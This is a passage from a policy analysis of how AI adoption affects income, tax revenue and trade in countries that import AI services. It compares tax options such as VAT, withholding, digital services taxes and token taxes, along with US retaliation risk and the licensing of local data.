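T is the share of household spending that goes to tradable goods, and N is the share that goes to local services. Tradable firms pay a share a of their revenue to foreign agents, and local services pay a share b. In Brazil, T is 0.364 and N is 0.354. If local services start paying 10% of their revenue to foreign agents, the denominator rises from 0.364 to 0.399, and income falls by about 9% unless tradable output grows by almost 10%. In Mexico, where households spend more on local services, tradable output would have to grow by almost 13%.

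In the basic model, cheaper agents don't reduce total spending on agents, because firms buy more agent work when the price falls. Once pay has reached the reservation wage, giving agents more local-service tasks therefore always lowers domestic income. Residents can still consume more, because the services cost less.

Levy Yeyati also measures domestic value added, the part of what people pay for a product that ends up as wages, profits and taxes inside the country. At constant prices, further adoption in Brazil's local services reduces domestic value added if the supplier's share exceeds about 0.15, however little the agents cost to run. For tradable firms, the threshold is about 0.66. In Mexico, the thresholds are 0.17 for local services and 0.45 for tradable firms. Thresholds are higher for tradable firms because an exporter whose costs fall can sell more abroad and earn the currency to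 pay for its agents.

These thresholds also set the maximum price at which a foreign agent adds to value added. In Brazil, an agent that takes over a local-service task must cost less than about 15% of what the worker cost, while one that takes over an exporter's task must cost less than 66%. In the 100-worker example, the firm pays $200,000 to replace $500,000 of work, or 40%, after allowing for supervision. By this test, the contract would reduce value added at a local accounting firm in either Brazil or Mexico. It would raise value added at an exporter in both countries, though only narrowly in Mexico.

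The choice of model can determine whether the bill exceeds the threshold. At the same wage, the five clerks who process 10,000 invoices a month would cost $2,500. The $440 bill for GPT-6.2 Astra is 18% of that, just above the threshold in both countries, while the $5.50 bill for GPT-6 Luna is 0.2%. Software built around the model adds to both bills, and how much providers can charge depends on the alternatives their customers have.

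Levy Yeyati's results are not forecasts for Brazil or Mexico, because Levy Yeyati uses spending and income accounts from 2014 and has no data on how many tasks agents perform, what they cost suppliers or how suppliers bargain. Using other years or ways of classifying industries gives local-service thresholds from 0.14 to 0.28. In the main version, Mexican exporters respond weakly to lower costs. Using a stronger response, estimated from American manufacturing, makes gains more likely.

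The most important condition is the reservation wage. If all displaced workers find other jobs, adopting AI where it saves money raises output, and the labor market adjusts through wages.

### Models in which importers gain

Trade models tend to be more optimistic. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Meets Trade*, use one that covers 76 economies and 45 industries. They first estimate how much more productive AI will make each industry over ten years:

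productivity gain = 30% × (share of tasks AI can speed up) × (rise in the share of firms using AI)

An industry with 40% of its tasks exposed and a 20-point rise in adoption gains 2.4%. The model then calculates how prices, exports and incomes change around the world.

In the economists' main scenario, AI raises income per person in every OECD country, by 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points a year. Importers gain because foreign software, finance and manufactured goods become cheaper, which accounts for half or more of the gain in some Latin American countries. But total gains there are small, at 0.03 to 0.2 points a year in Mexico and Colombia across the scenarios, partly because the economists expect only 2% to 10% of firms to use AI in their main operations by 2034.

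The model was also run for each country as if it didn't adopt AI and every other country did, to test whether it could rely on their progress. The median OECD country gained only about 0.03 points a year, or 0.3% over a decade. Its imports became cheaper, but its own firms lost customers to more productive competitors at home and abroad. For the United Kingdom and Israel, which export a lot of finance and software, that loss was about 0.2 points a year.

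According to the World Bank's *AI Could Boost Poland's Economy by up to 12% by 2035* (2026), AI could raise Poland's real GDP by between 1.3% and 12.1%, depending on how quickly Polish firms invest, how fast workers adapt and whether policy helps. Gmyrek, in *How to measure the economy-wide impact of AI*, describes Poland as the first country to which the Bank has applied its new economic model, which uses the ILO's exposure index. Ministries in other countries could ask the Bank for the same analysis.

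Two assumptions explain most of the disagreement between Filippucci and colleagues and Levy Yeyati. The trade model holds employment constant, so a dismissed clerk always finds another job. It also leaves out what firms pay for AI, on the grounds that competition among AI companies should keep prices low. In the 100-worker example, the two assumptions together would mean ignoring the $200,000 contract and counting all 100 people as still earning.

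The trade model is probably the better guide for a country like Denmark, where workers change jobs easily and wages are high compared with the price of AI. Levy Yeyati's model fits better where dismissed office workers struggle to find paid work and local firms have few suppliers to choose from. Adoption by exporters is beneficial in both models, as long as the agents are cheap enough.

### The government's budget

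Growth doesn't guarantee a healthier budget, even if everyone keeps a job. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, study the European Union, where taxes take about 37% of labor income and 20% of capital income. In their main scenario, capital, which includes AI, takes over another 5% of tasks in private business and 2.5% in public services. Output grows by 12%, but labor's share of income falls by about 4.5 points. Each point that moves from wages to profits costs the government the difference between the two tax rates:

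4.5 × (0.370 − 0.196) = about 0.8

The deficit therefore rises by about 0.8% of the economy's value added. Public services also cost more as the wages of teachers and nurses rise, which brings the total to 0.87%.

That result assumes that people want more healthcare and education as they get richer, and that the government provides them. If the government instead keeps the quantity of services fixed, the deficit falls by 1.54%. Services could grow by 7.3% without widening the deficit, which is less than the 11.3% that people would want.

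Europe is worse off if foreigners own the AI. When foreign investors own all the additional capital, the deficit rises by 2.9% whether or not public services expand. If governments can tax the profits where firms use the capital, the increase is only 0.8% with expanding services and 0.2% with fixed ones. The next section covers how a country might collect such a tax.

An importing country may lose revenue even if it taxes profits more heavily than wages. In the 100-worker example, profits are taxed at 25% and wages at 20%, but revenue falls from $120,000 to $95,000. The loss comes entirely from the $200,000 the firm sends abroad. If that money had stayed in the country as taxable profit, revenue would have risen to $145,000. A ministry should use the tax rates firms actually pay. If deductions reduce the firm's rate to 10%, revenue falls to $50,000 instead of $95,000.

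Bastani and colleagues leave out unemployment, which would increase the deficit. They also assume that pensions and other cash benefits grow as fast as the economy. If these payments only keep up with prices, spending on them falls by about 2% of value added, enough to turn the increase in the deficit into a decrease, but at pensioners' expense.

### What to collect, and what estimates miss

A finance ministry that wants its own estimate needs:

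- payments to foreign AI providers, by industry, from company tax returns and bank records
- the full cost of an automated task, including checking and corrections, compared with the local wage
- the number of people in each exposed occupation and their wages, from social security records
- export revenue, volumes and prices for each type of service
- the tax it actually collects on wages, profits and spending, as a share of each
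- what displaced workers earn a year later, and whether they pay tax on it
- who owns the firms that automate.

The cost of an automated task is the hardest figure to get. Levy Yeyati points out that published prices per token don't show what a finished task costs. A ministry could ask 50 firms for their cost records on a few common tasks, such as processing an invoice or answering a billing question.

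Estimates of lost income and tax revenue are too low if they count only layoffs. In the earlier example of a hiring freeze, 24,400 clerical jobs disappeared in three years without any layoffs. If each job paid $6,000 a year, taxed at 20%, the government would lose about $29 million a year in income tax.

Price cuts are just as easy to overlook. If an exporter with $10 million in annual sales gives its clients a 20% discount and keeps all its staff, national income falls by $2 million a year. This loss won't appear in employment figures or a count of contracts.

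Purchases through a foreign parent company are the hardest to see. A bank's subsidiary in Warsaw may use a model that its head office buys in New York and charges for under "group IT services". Filippucci and colleagues cite an estimate that services supplied through local subsidiaries are worth nearly twice the recorded cross-border trade. The parent can also take the saving by charging the subsidiary more. If the firm in the 100-worker example belonged to a foreign group that charged it an extra $300,000 for the AI, the firm would have no additional profit to tax, and the government would collect $20,000. Tax officials can look for subsidiaries whose payments to their parent rise in the same year their wage bill falls.

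## Taxing AI services bought from abroad

In the 100-worker example, automation costs the government $25,000 a year if the firm keeps the saving and $62,500 if it passes half of it on to customers. The $200,000 that the firm now pays a foreign provider seems the natural thing to tax instead. Some ways of taxing it are simple but barely apply to business contracts, while others could raise substantial revenue but risk provoking American tariffs.

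None of these taxes helps when a foreign client automates, because the client and the provider sign their contract abroad, which leaves the workers' own government with nothing to tax.

### VAT and sales tax

Value-added tax (VAT) is the easiest tax to start with because most countries already have one. Businesses add VAT to their prices and subtract the VAT they paid on purchases from the VAT they collected on sales, so the final customer bears the whole tax. A foreign provider that sells AI subscriptions to consumers registers with the importing country's tax office and charges them VAT. A business that buys from abroad reports the VAT itself and usually reclaims it in the same return.

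At a rate of 10%, the firm in the example reports $20,000 in VAT on its AI contract and reclaims all of it, so the government gets nothing. VAT is designed this way because a tax that businesses couldn't reclaim would pile up each time one firm sold to another. The tax does raise money from households. If a million people pay $20 a month for an AI subscription, a 10% VAT brings in $24 million a year.

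Banks, insurers and hospitals generally can't reclaim the VAT they pay on purchases, because they charge none on their main services. A bank with the same contract would pay the full $20,000, or $15,000 net of the resulting drop in profit tax. It pays no VAT on its own clerks' wages, so the tax slightly favors keeping them over buying the AI service. Single-stage taxes can also fall on business buyers. Bloomberg Government's *How Do US-Asia Trade Agreements Affect DSTs, FDDEI and VAT?* notes that Malaysia has a sales tax and a service tax instead of a VAT, and that businesses generally can't reclaim them.

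### Withholding tax

With a withholding tax, the buyer deducts the tax from its payment to a foreign seller and sends the money to its own government. Collection is easy because the tax office deals with a local firm it already knows. Whether the buyer or the seller ends up bearing the tax depends on their contract.

Suppose the rate is 10%. If the provider absorbs the tax, the firm still pays $200,000, of which $180,000 goes abroad and $20,000 goes to the government. Many software contracts prevent this by requiring the buyer to make up any tax withheld. The firm must then pay enough that $200,000 remains after the deduction:

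$200,000 ÷ 0.90 = $222,222

The government collects $22,222, but the firm's profit falls by the same amount, so the government loses $5,556 in profit tax at 25%. Its net gain is $16,667.

The tax office collects a similar amount whether the provider absorbs the tax or the buyer pays it on top, but the country becomes richer only in the first case. When the provider absorbs the tax, $20,000 that would have gone abroad stays at home. When the buyer pays it, the provider receives as much as before, and the money only moves from a local firm to the local treasury.

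A provider with a strong bargaining position tends to absorb more of the tax, because it is already charging close to what the buyer will bear. Levy Yeyati's formula from the previous section can show this. If both sides bargain as before, a tax at rate t on the payment changes the price to

price = s × (cost of a person doing the task) + (1 − s) × (supplier's own cost) ÷ (1 − t)

where s is the supplier's share of the saving. Take the same task as before, which costs $100 by hand and $10 for the supplier to run. If the supplier gets 66% of the saving, a 10% tax raises the price from $69.40 to $69.78 and collects $6.98, so the supplier bears about 95% of it. If the supplier gets only 15%, the price rises from $23.50 to $24.44, and the buyer bears almost 40% of the $2.44 collected.

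The formula suits negotiated contracts better than public price lists. A provider that sells to everyone on the same terms can add a country's tax to customers' bills there, much as OpenAI already charges 10% more to process data in a particular region.

Tax treaties often rule out the tax. Most let a country tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has an office or other fixed base there. Some make an exception for royalties, which leads to lawsuits over whether software payments count as royalties. India's Supreme Court decided in 2021 that payments for off-the-shelf software do not. Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, puts the usual treaty limits on royalty and dividend withholding between the low single digits and the mid-teens in percent. The paper also notes that European customers of a provider such as OpenAI contract with its Irish company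 or its American parent. A ministry should therefore check any treaties it has with Ireland and the United States.

A withholding tax also misses small purchases, because a shop that pays for a chatbot by credit card is unlikely to withhold anything. A firm that buys a model through the local branch of an American cloud company makes a domestic payment, so the tax has to apply when the branch pays its parent.

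### Digital services taxes

A digital services tax (DST) falls on the revenue, not the profit, that large digital companies earn in a country. The companies calculate and pay it themselves. Governments chose revenue because a multinational can easily record its profits elsewhere but has more trouble hiding where its customers are.

According to CCIA (2026), a technology trade association that opposes these taxes, Britain, France, Italy, Spain and Austria collected about $3.6 billion from them in 2025, 20% more than in 2024. Britain's 2% tax raised the most, $1.25 billion, but that is only about 0.1% of all British tax revenue.

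Most existing DSTs would raise nothing from the $200,000 contract. Britain's covers search engines, social media and online marketplaces, and Austria's covers online advertising, so neither would apply to a model that reads invoices. A country that extended a 3% tax to AI services would collect $6,000 from the contract if the provider didn't raise its price.

A foreign AI provider may well pass a tax on to its customers. After Britain introduced its digital services tax in 2020, Google added a 2% fee to advertisements shown there and Amazon raised the fees it charges sellers. The provider of a model that firms use to sort invoices has less room to add a fee, because those firms have several alternatives, while advertisers had few alternatives to Google.

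### Significant economic presence

Ordinary profit tax applies to a foreign company only if it has some physical base in the country. Several governments have changed their laws so that enough local sales or users count as a taxable presence too. The tax office usually can't see the company's real profit on those sales, so it assumes one:

tax = local revenue × assumed profit margin × profit tax rate

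Kenya replaced its DST with a rule of this kind in December 2024. The rule treats 10% of revenue as profit and taxes that profit at 30%, which comes to 3% of revenue, or $6,000 on the example contract. In 2025 Kenya removed the threshold that had exempted small sellers. Nigeria has had a similar rule since 2020. Its tax office has assumed a 20% profit margin, also taxed at 30%, which comes to 6% of revenue, or $12,000.

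The foreign company has to register and file a return. A company with no staff or property in Nairobi may not bother, so governments usually back the tax by threatening to order banks and payment companies to withhold the money.

Treaties also limit taxes based on economic presence. India has had an economic presence rule since 2021, but its treaties protect companies from the United States, Ireland and many other countries. Neither Kenya nor Nigeria has an income tax treaty with the United States, so both can apply their rules to American providers. However, these rules are effectively digital services taxes, and the US government could easily treat them that way.

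### A tax on tokens

Proposals to tax AI by the token multiplied in 2026. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, set out the fullest design. AI companies would pay a percentage of what they bill for tokens to the government of the country where the customer is, wherever the servers are. Companies below a revenue threshold would pay nothing.

A company might report fewer tokens than it sold, so the cloud company that runs the model would first check the count from outside the model. If that failed, it would apply a standard rate for that type of model and language, an idea borrowed from how Norway taxes oil. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the provider's systems. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that the first two steps are still unsolved research problems. Most importing countries would also have to negotiate the cloud company's cooperation, because it is foreign too.

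But a tax set as a percentage of the bill hardly needs a token count. A tax office can compare the provider's return with its customers' invoices, as it does for VAT. Such a tax is essentially a VAT with a higher rate for AI.

Counting tokens matters if the tax is a fixed amount per token, but such a tax would fall very unevenly. Suppose the tax is $1 per million tokens and the whole $200,000 contract buys tokens, in the same mix as the invoice-reading example. At GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, the money buys about 16 billion tokens and the tax is $16,000, or 8% of the contract. At GPT-6 Luna's prices, it buys about 1.3 trillion tokens and the tax is $1.3 million, or more than 600% of the contract. The firm that chose the cheaper model would therefore pay far more tax. Some languages also need more tokens to express the same sentence, so their speakers would pay more.

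Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption, such as chatbot use at home, and exempt business use, so the $200,000 contract would not be taxed. This undermines much of their case, because they want the tax to offset the revenue and jobs lost to automation, and the contracts that replace workers are business contracts.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026) propose the exemption in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* because a tax on something firms use in production pushes them toward costlier methods, and the country produces less. It is better to let firms produce as cheaply as they can and tax what people buy. Most of the surcharges Korinek and Lockwood consider are meant for a later stage, when labor has lost much of its share of income. For economies like today's, they recommend relying on taxes on earnings and broad taxes on consumption.

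### Moving tax from payrolls to profits

A government can tax local firms on what they save by using AI, without taxing the foreign companies that sell it. If taxes on profits were higher and taxes on wages were lower, automation would reduce tax revenue by less.

How far a country can shift taxes from wages to profits depends on the relative size of the two tax bases. Suppose taxable wages are three times taxable profits. Cutting the tax on wages by two points, from 20% to 18%, then requires raising the tax on profits by six points, from 25% to 31%, to keep revenue the same.

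| | Tax before automation | Tax after, firm keeps the saving | Tax after, half goes to lower prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% on wages, 25% on profits | $120,000 | $95,000 | $57,500 |
| 18% on wages, 31% on profits | $108,000 | $111,000 | $64,500 |

After the shift, automation no longer costs the government money if the firm keeps the saving, but the shift helps much less if competition forces the firm to cut its prices. The shift raises no revenue from the $200,000 itself, because the firm deducts it as a cost.

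Bastani and colleagues find that automation widens the budget deficit more than three times as much in Slovakia and Greece as in Luxembourg and the Netherlands. The difference comes mainly from how much more heavily each country taxes labor than capital.

A higher profit tax can discourage investment. Korinek and Lockwood suggest taxing rents, meaning returns above what a company needs to make an investment worthwhile, because a tax on rents doesn't have this effect. In theory, a government can do this by letting firms deduct the full cost of investments immediately but not deduct interest. In practice, a high return may be the reward for a risk that paid off rather than a rent. A foreign-owned firm can also avoid the tax if its parent charges it more, so governments should limit deductions for payments to related companies abroad before raising the rate.

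### What each tax raises

The amounts below are for the $200,000 contract alone, after the profit tax the government loses when the buyer's costs go up.

| Tax | If the provider absorbs it | If the buyer pays it on top |
|---|---|---|
| 10% VAT, ordinary firm | 0 | 0 |
| 10% VAT, bank | – | $15,000 |
| 10% withholding tax | $20,000 | $16,667 |
| 3% DST extended to AI | $6,000 | $4,639 |
| Kenya's economic presence rule | $6,000 | $4,639 |
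| Nigeria's economic presence rule | $12,000 | $9,574 |
| 10% token tax, business use exempt | 0 | 0 |
| Higher profit tax | 0 | 0 |

Even the largest amount is well below the $62,500 the government loses when half the saving goes to lower prices. If the example country with 50 million workers lost 520,000 jobs in this way, its firms would send about $1 billion a year to providers. A 10% withholding tax would raise at most $104 million, while the government would lose $325 million.

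### Would an AI tax defeat itself?

Critics' main objections to AI taxes are that they shrink the taxed activity, push it abroad, and slow the country's adoption of AI. Wossnig attributes the sharpest version of this criticism to the commentator Dave Friedman, who argues that a token is only an internal accounting unit, which providers can redefine to cut their tax bill. Friedman also argues that falling prices would soon make any fixed rate absurd, and that a tax on domestic providers subsidizes foreign ones.

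Friedman was writing about an American tax on American companies. Wossnig tests the objections by simulating a country modeled on Britain that imports its AI. In the simulation, the AI's foreign owner charges well above cost, and the markup leaves the country as a license fee worth about 13% of national output each year. Ordinary corporate tax misses almost all of it because firms deduct the fee. A 10% levy on AI revenue raises 3.7% of output.

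Wossnig then raises the levy step by step to 40% and lets the provider supply less when the levy leaves it with less. Tax revenue is 5% to 25% lower than if the provider didn't react, but it keeps rising with the rate. Output falls to about 78% of its untaxed level. Because the model limits how much damage the tax can do in any one period, the results don't rule out that revenue peaks at some rate.

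Moving the servers abroad doesn't change what the levy collects, because the levy by definition applies to sales in the country wherever the computing happens. But in the test where the owner can record its fees in a low-tax country, revenue from a full set of taxes drops from about 7.6% to 5.3% of output. An importing country's revenue therefore depends more on where the owner records its fees than on where the servers are.

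These percentages are not a sound basis for a budget. The size of the markup is an assumption, and Wossnig acknowledges that AI companies are still losing money. The modeled levy also falls on the value AI adds, not on gross revenue, so its 10% rate is not comparable to a 10% digital services tax.

Korinek and Lockwood advise against taxing business contracts for AI services because they are inputs to production, while Wossnig favors taxing them because that is where the foreign owner makes its profit. Either can be right, depending on how far the price exceeds the provider's cost. If a provider charges $200,000 for a service that costs it $190,000 to supply, a tax on the contract falls on the buyer and discourages a useful purchase. If the service costs $20,000 to supply, the tax falls mostly on the provider's markup and the buyer pays little more. Korinek and Lockwood's primer itself favors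 taxing markups of that kind. A government rarely knows a provider's costs, but it can see whether several providers and open-weight models compete for the same work. Where they do, the markup is probably small.

The objection that a tax would slow adoption is weak in the 100-worker example. The firm replaces $500,000 of work with a $200,000 contract, so the AI bill would have to more than double before the firm preferred to keep its staff. A 10% tax won't change that decision or save the jobs. The tax could matter for tasks where AI is only slightly cheaper than staff, and it matters most for exporters. An accounting firm in Manila that serves Australian clients and pays 11% more for its models competes with firms in Hanoi that don't. VAT avoids this problem because exporters reclaim it. A government that uses any other AI tax should refund it on exported services.

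One argument for deliberately slowing some automation applies less well to small countries that import AI. Korinek and Lockwood cite work by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz showing that when compensating workers is costly, a government can do better by discouraging technology that replaces them. That argument is about steering invention, and small importing countries have little influence over what providers in San Francisco or Hangzhou invent.

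### American retaliation

The United States regards DSTs as discrimination against its companies. Between 2019 and 2021 it investigated several of these taxes under Section 301, a law that allows tariffs against unfair foreign practices. It announced 25% tariffs on goods from six countries, then suspended them while negotiations continued.

India and Canada have since dropped such taxes under pressure. India abolished its 2% levy on foreign online sellers in 2024 and its 6% levy on online advertising in April 2025. Canada withdrew its 3% tax in June 2025, a day before the first payments were due, after US President Donald Trump had broken off trade talks over it. The European taxes have survived, and in July 2026 CCIA was still complaining that the US government had not used its powers against them.

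Trump has threatened a 100% tariff on "any and all Goods" from any country that imposes a digital services tax, regardless of its trade agreement (Xinhua, *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax*, 2026). He made the threat on June 26, 2026, a day after the EU ratified its trade deal with Washington (Stan, *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*, 2026). The legal basis for such a tariff is doubtful. In February the Supreme Court struck down the "reciprocal" tariffs that Trump had imposed under emergency powers, and the 10% tariff that replaced them could last only 150 days. He could still use Section 301, but it requires an investigation first.

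The United States has also been writing limits on digital taxes into trade agreements. *Comparing the Digital Trade Provisions in the New U.S. Trade Deals* (2026) finds the same clause in nine of them. The partner promises not to impose DSTs "or similar taxes" that discriminate against American companies "in law or in fact". According to CCIA's *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions* (2026), the ten agreements it covers take effect once both sides have confirmed that their legal procedures are complete. Those with Cambodia and Taiwan start immediately, those with Ecuador, El Salvador and Guatemala within 30 days, those with Argentina, Bangladesh, Jordan and Malaysia after 60 days, and the one with Indonesia after 90. The next section covers the agreements' data clauses.

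The words "in fact" matter because a tax can fall mainly on American companies even if the law never mentions the United States. If it applies only to companies with more than €750 million in worldwide revenue, for example, nearly all of those that pay may be American. A tax with no threshold is much easier to defend because it also falls on DeepSeek, Mistral and small local software sellers. Bloomberg Government reports that Cambodia and Malaysia made a similar promise about VAT. They can still charge it on AI subscriptions as long as every seller faces the same rule. KPMG's *Trade agreements with Cambodia, Malaysia, and Thailand include commitments* (2025) describes a similar commitment by Thailand in a looser framework document.

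Giving up digital taxes removes one reason for US tariffs, but a country can still face them for other reasons. On November 25, 2026, the US trade representative proposed new Section 301 duties on 14 economies. The list in EconoTimes' *USTR Proposes Tariffs on 14 Economies as Markets Slide* (2026) includes Cambodia and Malaysia, which had accepted the clause, and India, which had abolished its levies. USTR (2026) gave excess factory capacity as the reason for the duties, which is unrelated to digital taxes.

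### The minimum tax and the UN talks

International agreements offer importing countries little for now. In 2021, more than 130 countries agreed to a plan that would let the countries where customers are located tax a share of the largest multinationals' profits. In return, countries would drop their digital services taxes (DSTs). This part of the agreement never took effect, and the second Trump administration withdrew American support. Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy* reports that participating countries have asked the OECD, the group of mostly rich countries that hosts the talks, to plan further work.

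Many countries have the other part of the 2021 deal, a 15% global minimum tax. It applies to groups with more than €750 million in annual revenue and lets a government top up the tax on profits that a group reports in its country if they are taxed at less than 15%. In January 2026 the participating countries agreed to exempt American groups from the rules that let other governments tax their worldwide profits, but a country can still top up the tax on an American company's local subsidiary. The top-up raises nothing from the $200,000 contract if the customer signed it with a company in Dublin, because the provider then reports no profit in the customer's country.

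Developing countries, led by the African group, have taken the issue to the United Nations, where governments are negotiating a framework convention on tax and a protocol on cross-border services in a digital economy. They aim to finish both in 2027. The protocol could establish that a country may tax services its residents buy from abroad even if the seller has no office there. The United States left the talks in February 2025 and would not be bound by the protocol unless it joined. The protocol's main benefit could therefore be to change the rules between importing countries and places such as Ireland or Singapore, through which American providers sell. In the meantime, a ministry that renegotiates a tax treaty can ask for the clause on automated digital services that the UN added to its model treaty in 2021.

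### A rule for a small country

Before it taxes foreign AI, a government that sells goods to the United States can compare two amounts:

tax that foreigners would bear > chance of retaliation × income lost to retaliation

In the example country's worst case, $1 billion a year goes to providers, and a 3% DST on AI would raise about $31 million if the providers absorbed all of it. Suppose the country exports $10 billion of goods to the United States and keeps 40 cents of each dollar as income. If a 25% tariff cut those exports by a fifth, the country would lose $800 million of income a year, so the tax would be worth it only if the chance of retaliation were below 4%. If a 100% tariff halved the exports, the loss would be $2 billion and the chance would have to be below 1.6%. These limits are somewhat too low because exporters would find some other buyers, but after Trump's threat a government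 can hardly assume the risk is that small.

For a country that exports little to the United States, a digital services tax (DST) would be worthwhile even if retaliation were certain. With $200 million of exports, the 25% tariff would cost the country $16 million, less than the DST would raise. Irwin and colleagues also suggest that countries act together, as the EU did with its privacy law, since tariffs on 27 countries would cost American importers much more than tariffs on one. A small country can write its tax to take effect only when a certain number of neighbors have passed the same one.

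For most small exporters, this means charging VAT on AI subscriptions from every foreign seller, closing the loopholes in profit tax, and applying to AI any withholding tax they already apply to other foreign technical services, where treaties allow. These measures treat AI like any other purchase, so they are hard to call discriminatory. A separate DST, economic presence rule or token tax should wait until it passes the test above. Services exporters have more reason for caution than most, because a new tax on American AI companies would help the sponsors of the HIRE Act argue for its 25% tax on outsourcing.

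Wossnig points to another response, backing open-weight models and other competitors until the providers' markup shrinks. This provokes nobody and makes AI cheaper for local firms, but it raises no revenue, so the budget problem remains.

### Signs that a tax is failing

A government that taxes imported AI services should first check prices. If it introduces a 10% withholding tax and a provider raises its quotes to local firms by 11% but not its quotes in a neighboring country, local buyers are paying the whole tax. The tax may still be worth keeping for the revenue, but the government should stop describing it as a tax on foreign companies.

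Payments to foreign providers should grow as more firms use AI. If the employer survey shows use rising while recorded payments fall, buyers have probably switched to cloud resellers, company credit cards or contracts signed by a parent company abroad. Other warning signs are a sudden cluster of contracts with companies in one treaty country and a rise in subscribers who give a business tax number, some of whom will be households avoiding VAT.

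After a country shifts toward taxing profits, officials should look at firms whose wage bills have fallen, because their profits ought to rise. If these firms report the same margins as before and larger payments to related companies, the savings on wages have gone abroad untaxed.

Exporters usually complain about any new cost, so their complaints are weak evidence of harm unless lost contracts follow. US retaliation is easier to anticipate, because the US trade representative has to publish a notice and consult before imposing Section 301 tariffs. That leaves time to amend or suspend a tax if the law that created it lets the finance minister do so without a new vote in parliament.

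## Using data as a lever

Taxes on foreign AI raise modest sums and can provoke tariffs, but an importing country may also have data that providers want. Frontier models learn from text, speech, images and records of people at work, and some of that material exists in only one country. *AI and the Global South* (Danish, 2026), a paper for the South Centre, an organization of developing countries, counts data among these countries' most valuable AI assets. It also warns that they could end up supplying data and cheap labor while the returns go elsewhere.

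### Which data a provider would pay for

A provider will weigh a dataset's price against what the data would earn it and what an equivalent would cost:

highest price = the smaller of (profit the data adds) and (cost of a substitute)

Text on the open web is worth almost nothing in a negotiation, because providers have already copied it. That includes most news sites, Wikipedia, published laws and government reports.

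Recorded speech in a smaller language is scarcer, but a provider can pay people to make more. If speakers and transcribers in Cebu would produce an hour of Cebuano for $50, 1,000 hours would cost $50,000, and a ministry can't charge much more than that for its own recordings. Unpublished court files and land registers are harder to replace, but a model trained on Ghanaian land titles earns money only in Ghana. Hospital records that follow a million patients for 20 years are worth far more, because nobody can recreate them quickly and what they show about a disease is useful everywhere.

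Governments have little control over the expert work used to train AI, because providers hire accountants and doctors online to write and grade examples without going through a ministry. Outsourcing contracts usually give the foreign client ownership of call recordings and case notes, so an American airline can train a voice model on calls handled by the agents in Cebu it plans to replace.

### Payment for training on copyrighted work

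An Indian government committee proposed an unusually broad licensing scheme in December 2025, according to IP Helpdesk's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025), a notice from a European Commission advice service. AI developers would automatically get a license to train on any copyrighted work they can lawfully access, and authors could not refuse. Developers that sell their models would pay a fixed percentage of their worldwide revenue to a single nonprofit, which would distribute the money to creators. The committee did not set the percentage.

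The Indian government's committee on AI and copyright promised a second paper by February 2026 but had not prepared it by October (Hindustan Times, *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months*, 2026). Meanwhile, the Delhi High Court refused to stop OpenAI from training on articles by the news agency ANI. The judge held provisionally that the training did not infringe copyright, and reasoned that needing licenses from many sources would make models, including Indian ones, uneconomic (Thyagarajan, in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, July 2026). The ruling doesn't settle whether other developers need licenses, but a provider that expects to win in court has little reason to pay for them.

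Even if the money came in, it might not reach creators. *Takshashila Policy Advisory* (2026), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, cites a labor welfare fund where officials had collected but not paid out 52 billion rupees (more than $500 million). It also objects that a single body would set the price without any market to test it.

Brazil's bill would give creators more control by letting them forbid AI training on their work and requiring payment if they don't, according to Interspace Music's *Brazil's AI Bill Would Let Rightsholders Block Training Data*. Research institutions, libraries and museums would be exempt. The Senate passed the bill in December 2024, but it was still in the lower house in late November 2026. Leitão's *Após agro, Bíblia e bala, Congresso ganha a bancada das big techs* (2026) reports that deputies allied with the technology companies keep delaying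 a vote.

Brazil's culture ministry found that a law requiring payment only for AI training done in Brazil would collect almost nothing from providers, because they train their models abroad. Other countries that import AI face the same problem. In *Impactos na Comunicação Social do PL 2338/2023* (2026), slides for the Conselho de Comunicação Social, an advisory council of Congress, the ministry proposes that companies pay whenever they sell a model in Brazil, wherever they trained it. It also wants individual authors to have a right to payment that they can't sign away. Without a law, the newspaper Folha de S.Paulo sued OpenAI and settled, and the ministry fears that only large media companies will get paid this way.

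Both countries also have to decide what to charge their own developers. *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (Senado Notícias, 2026) reports that Sérgio Branco of a Rio technology institute warned at the same event against rules that discourage Brazilians from building models. Exempting companies below a revenue threshold would solve most of this problem.

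### Royalties per worker

Suppose AI companies earn $100 billion a year worldwide and pay 2% of it into a single international pool. A country whose authors own 1% of the works gets $20 million. In the example country with 50 million workers, that is

$20 million ÷ 50 million = $0.40 per worker per year

If the money goes only to 50,000 writers, journalists and musicians, each gets $400, less the cost of running the scheme, and a displaced accounts clerk gets nothing. The whole sum is about 6% of the $325 million in tax that the government would lose in the worst case.

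India's formula would raise far more in theory, because each country would take a percentage of providers' worldwide revenue. At 2%, the example country would collect $2 billion, or $40 per worker. But its firms pay providers only about $1 billion a year in the worst case, so providers would be better off leaving. If 30 countries each charged 2%, providers would owe 60% of their worldwide revenue. Only a very large market could hope to enforce such a rule, so a small country should base any royalty on local sales.

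A royalty on local sales is economically close to the digital taxes in the previous section, and the US government could treat it as one. The best reason to adopt it is fairness to authors, and it won't pay for labor market adjustment.

### Public datasets and community licenses

Giving data away can do more for workers than selling it. Volunteers in Rwanda recorded more than 2,000 hours of Kinyarwanda for Common Voice, a speech collection run by the Mozilla Foundation and free for anyone to use. Rwanda earned nothing from foreign companies that used the recordings, but Rwandan developers used them to build a telephone service that gave health information during the pandemic, which even a farmer who couldn't read could use.

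Community licenses are meant to preserve the local benefits of data while charging users who can afford to pay. Under the Nwulite Obodo license, which legal researchers at the University of Pretoria drafted for African language data, people in developing countries can use a dataset freely, and users from richer countries are asked to give something back. In 2018, Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected about 300 hours of speech in ten days. It used the recordings to build its own speech recognition and lets others use them only for projects that benefit Māori.

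A license can also set its terms by company size. Meta's license for its Llama models required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. A language-data license could use a much lower threshold, such as $100 million in annual revenue.

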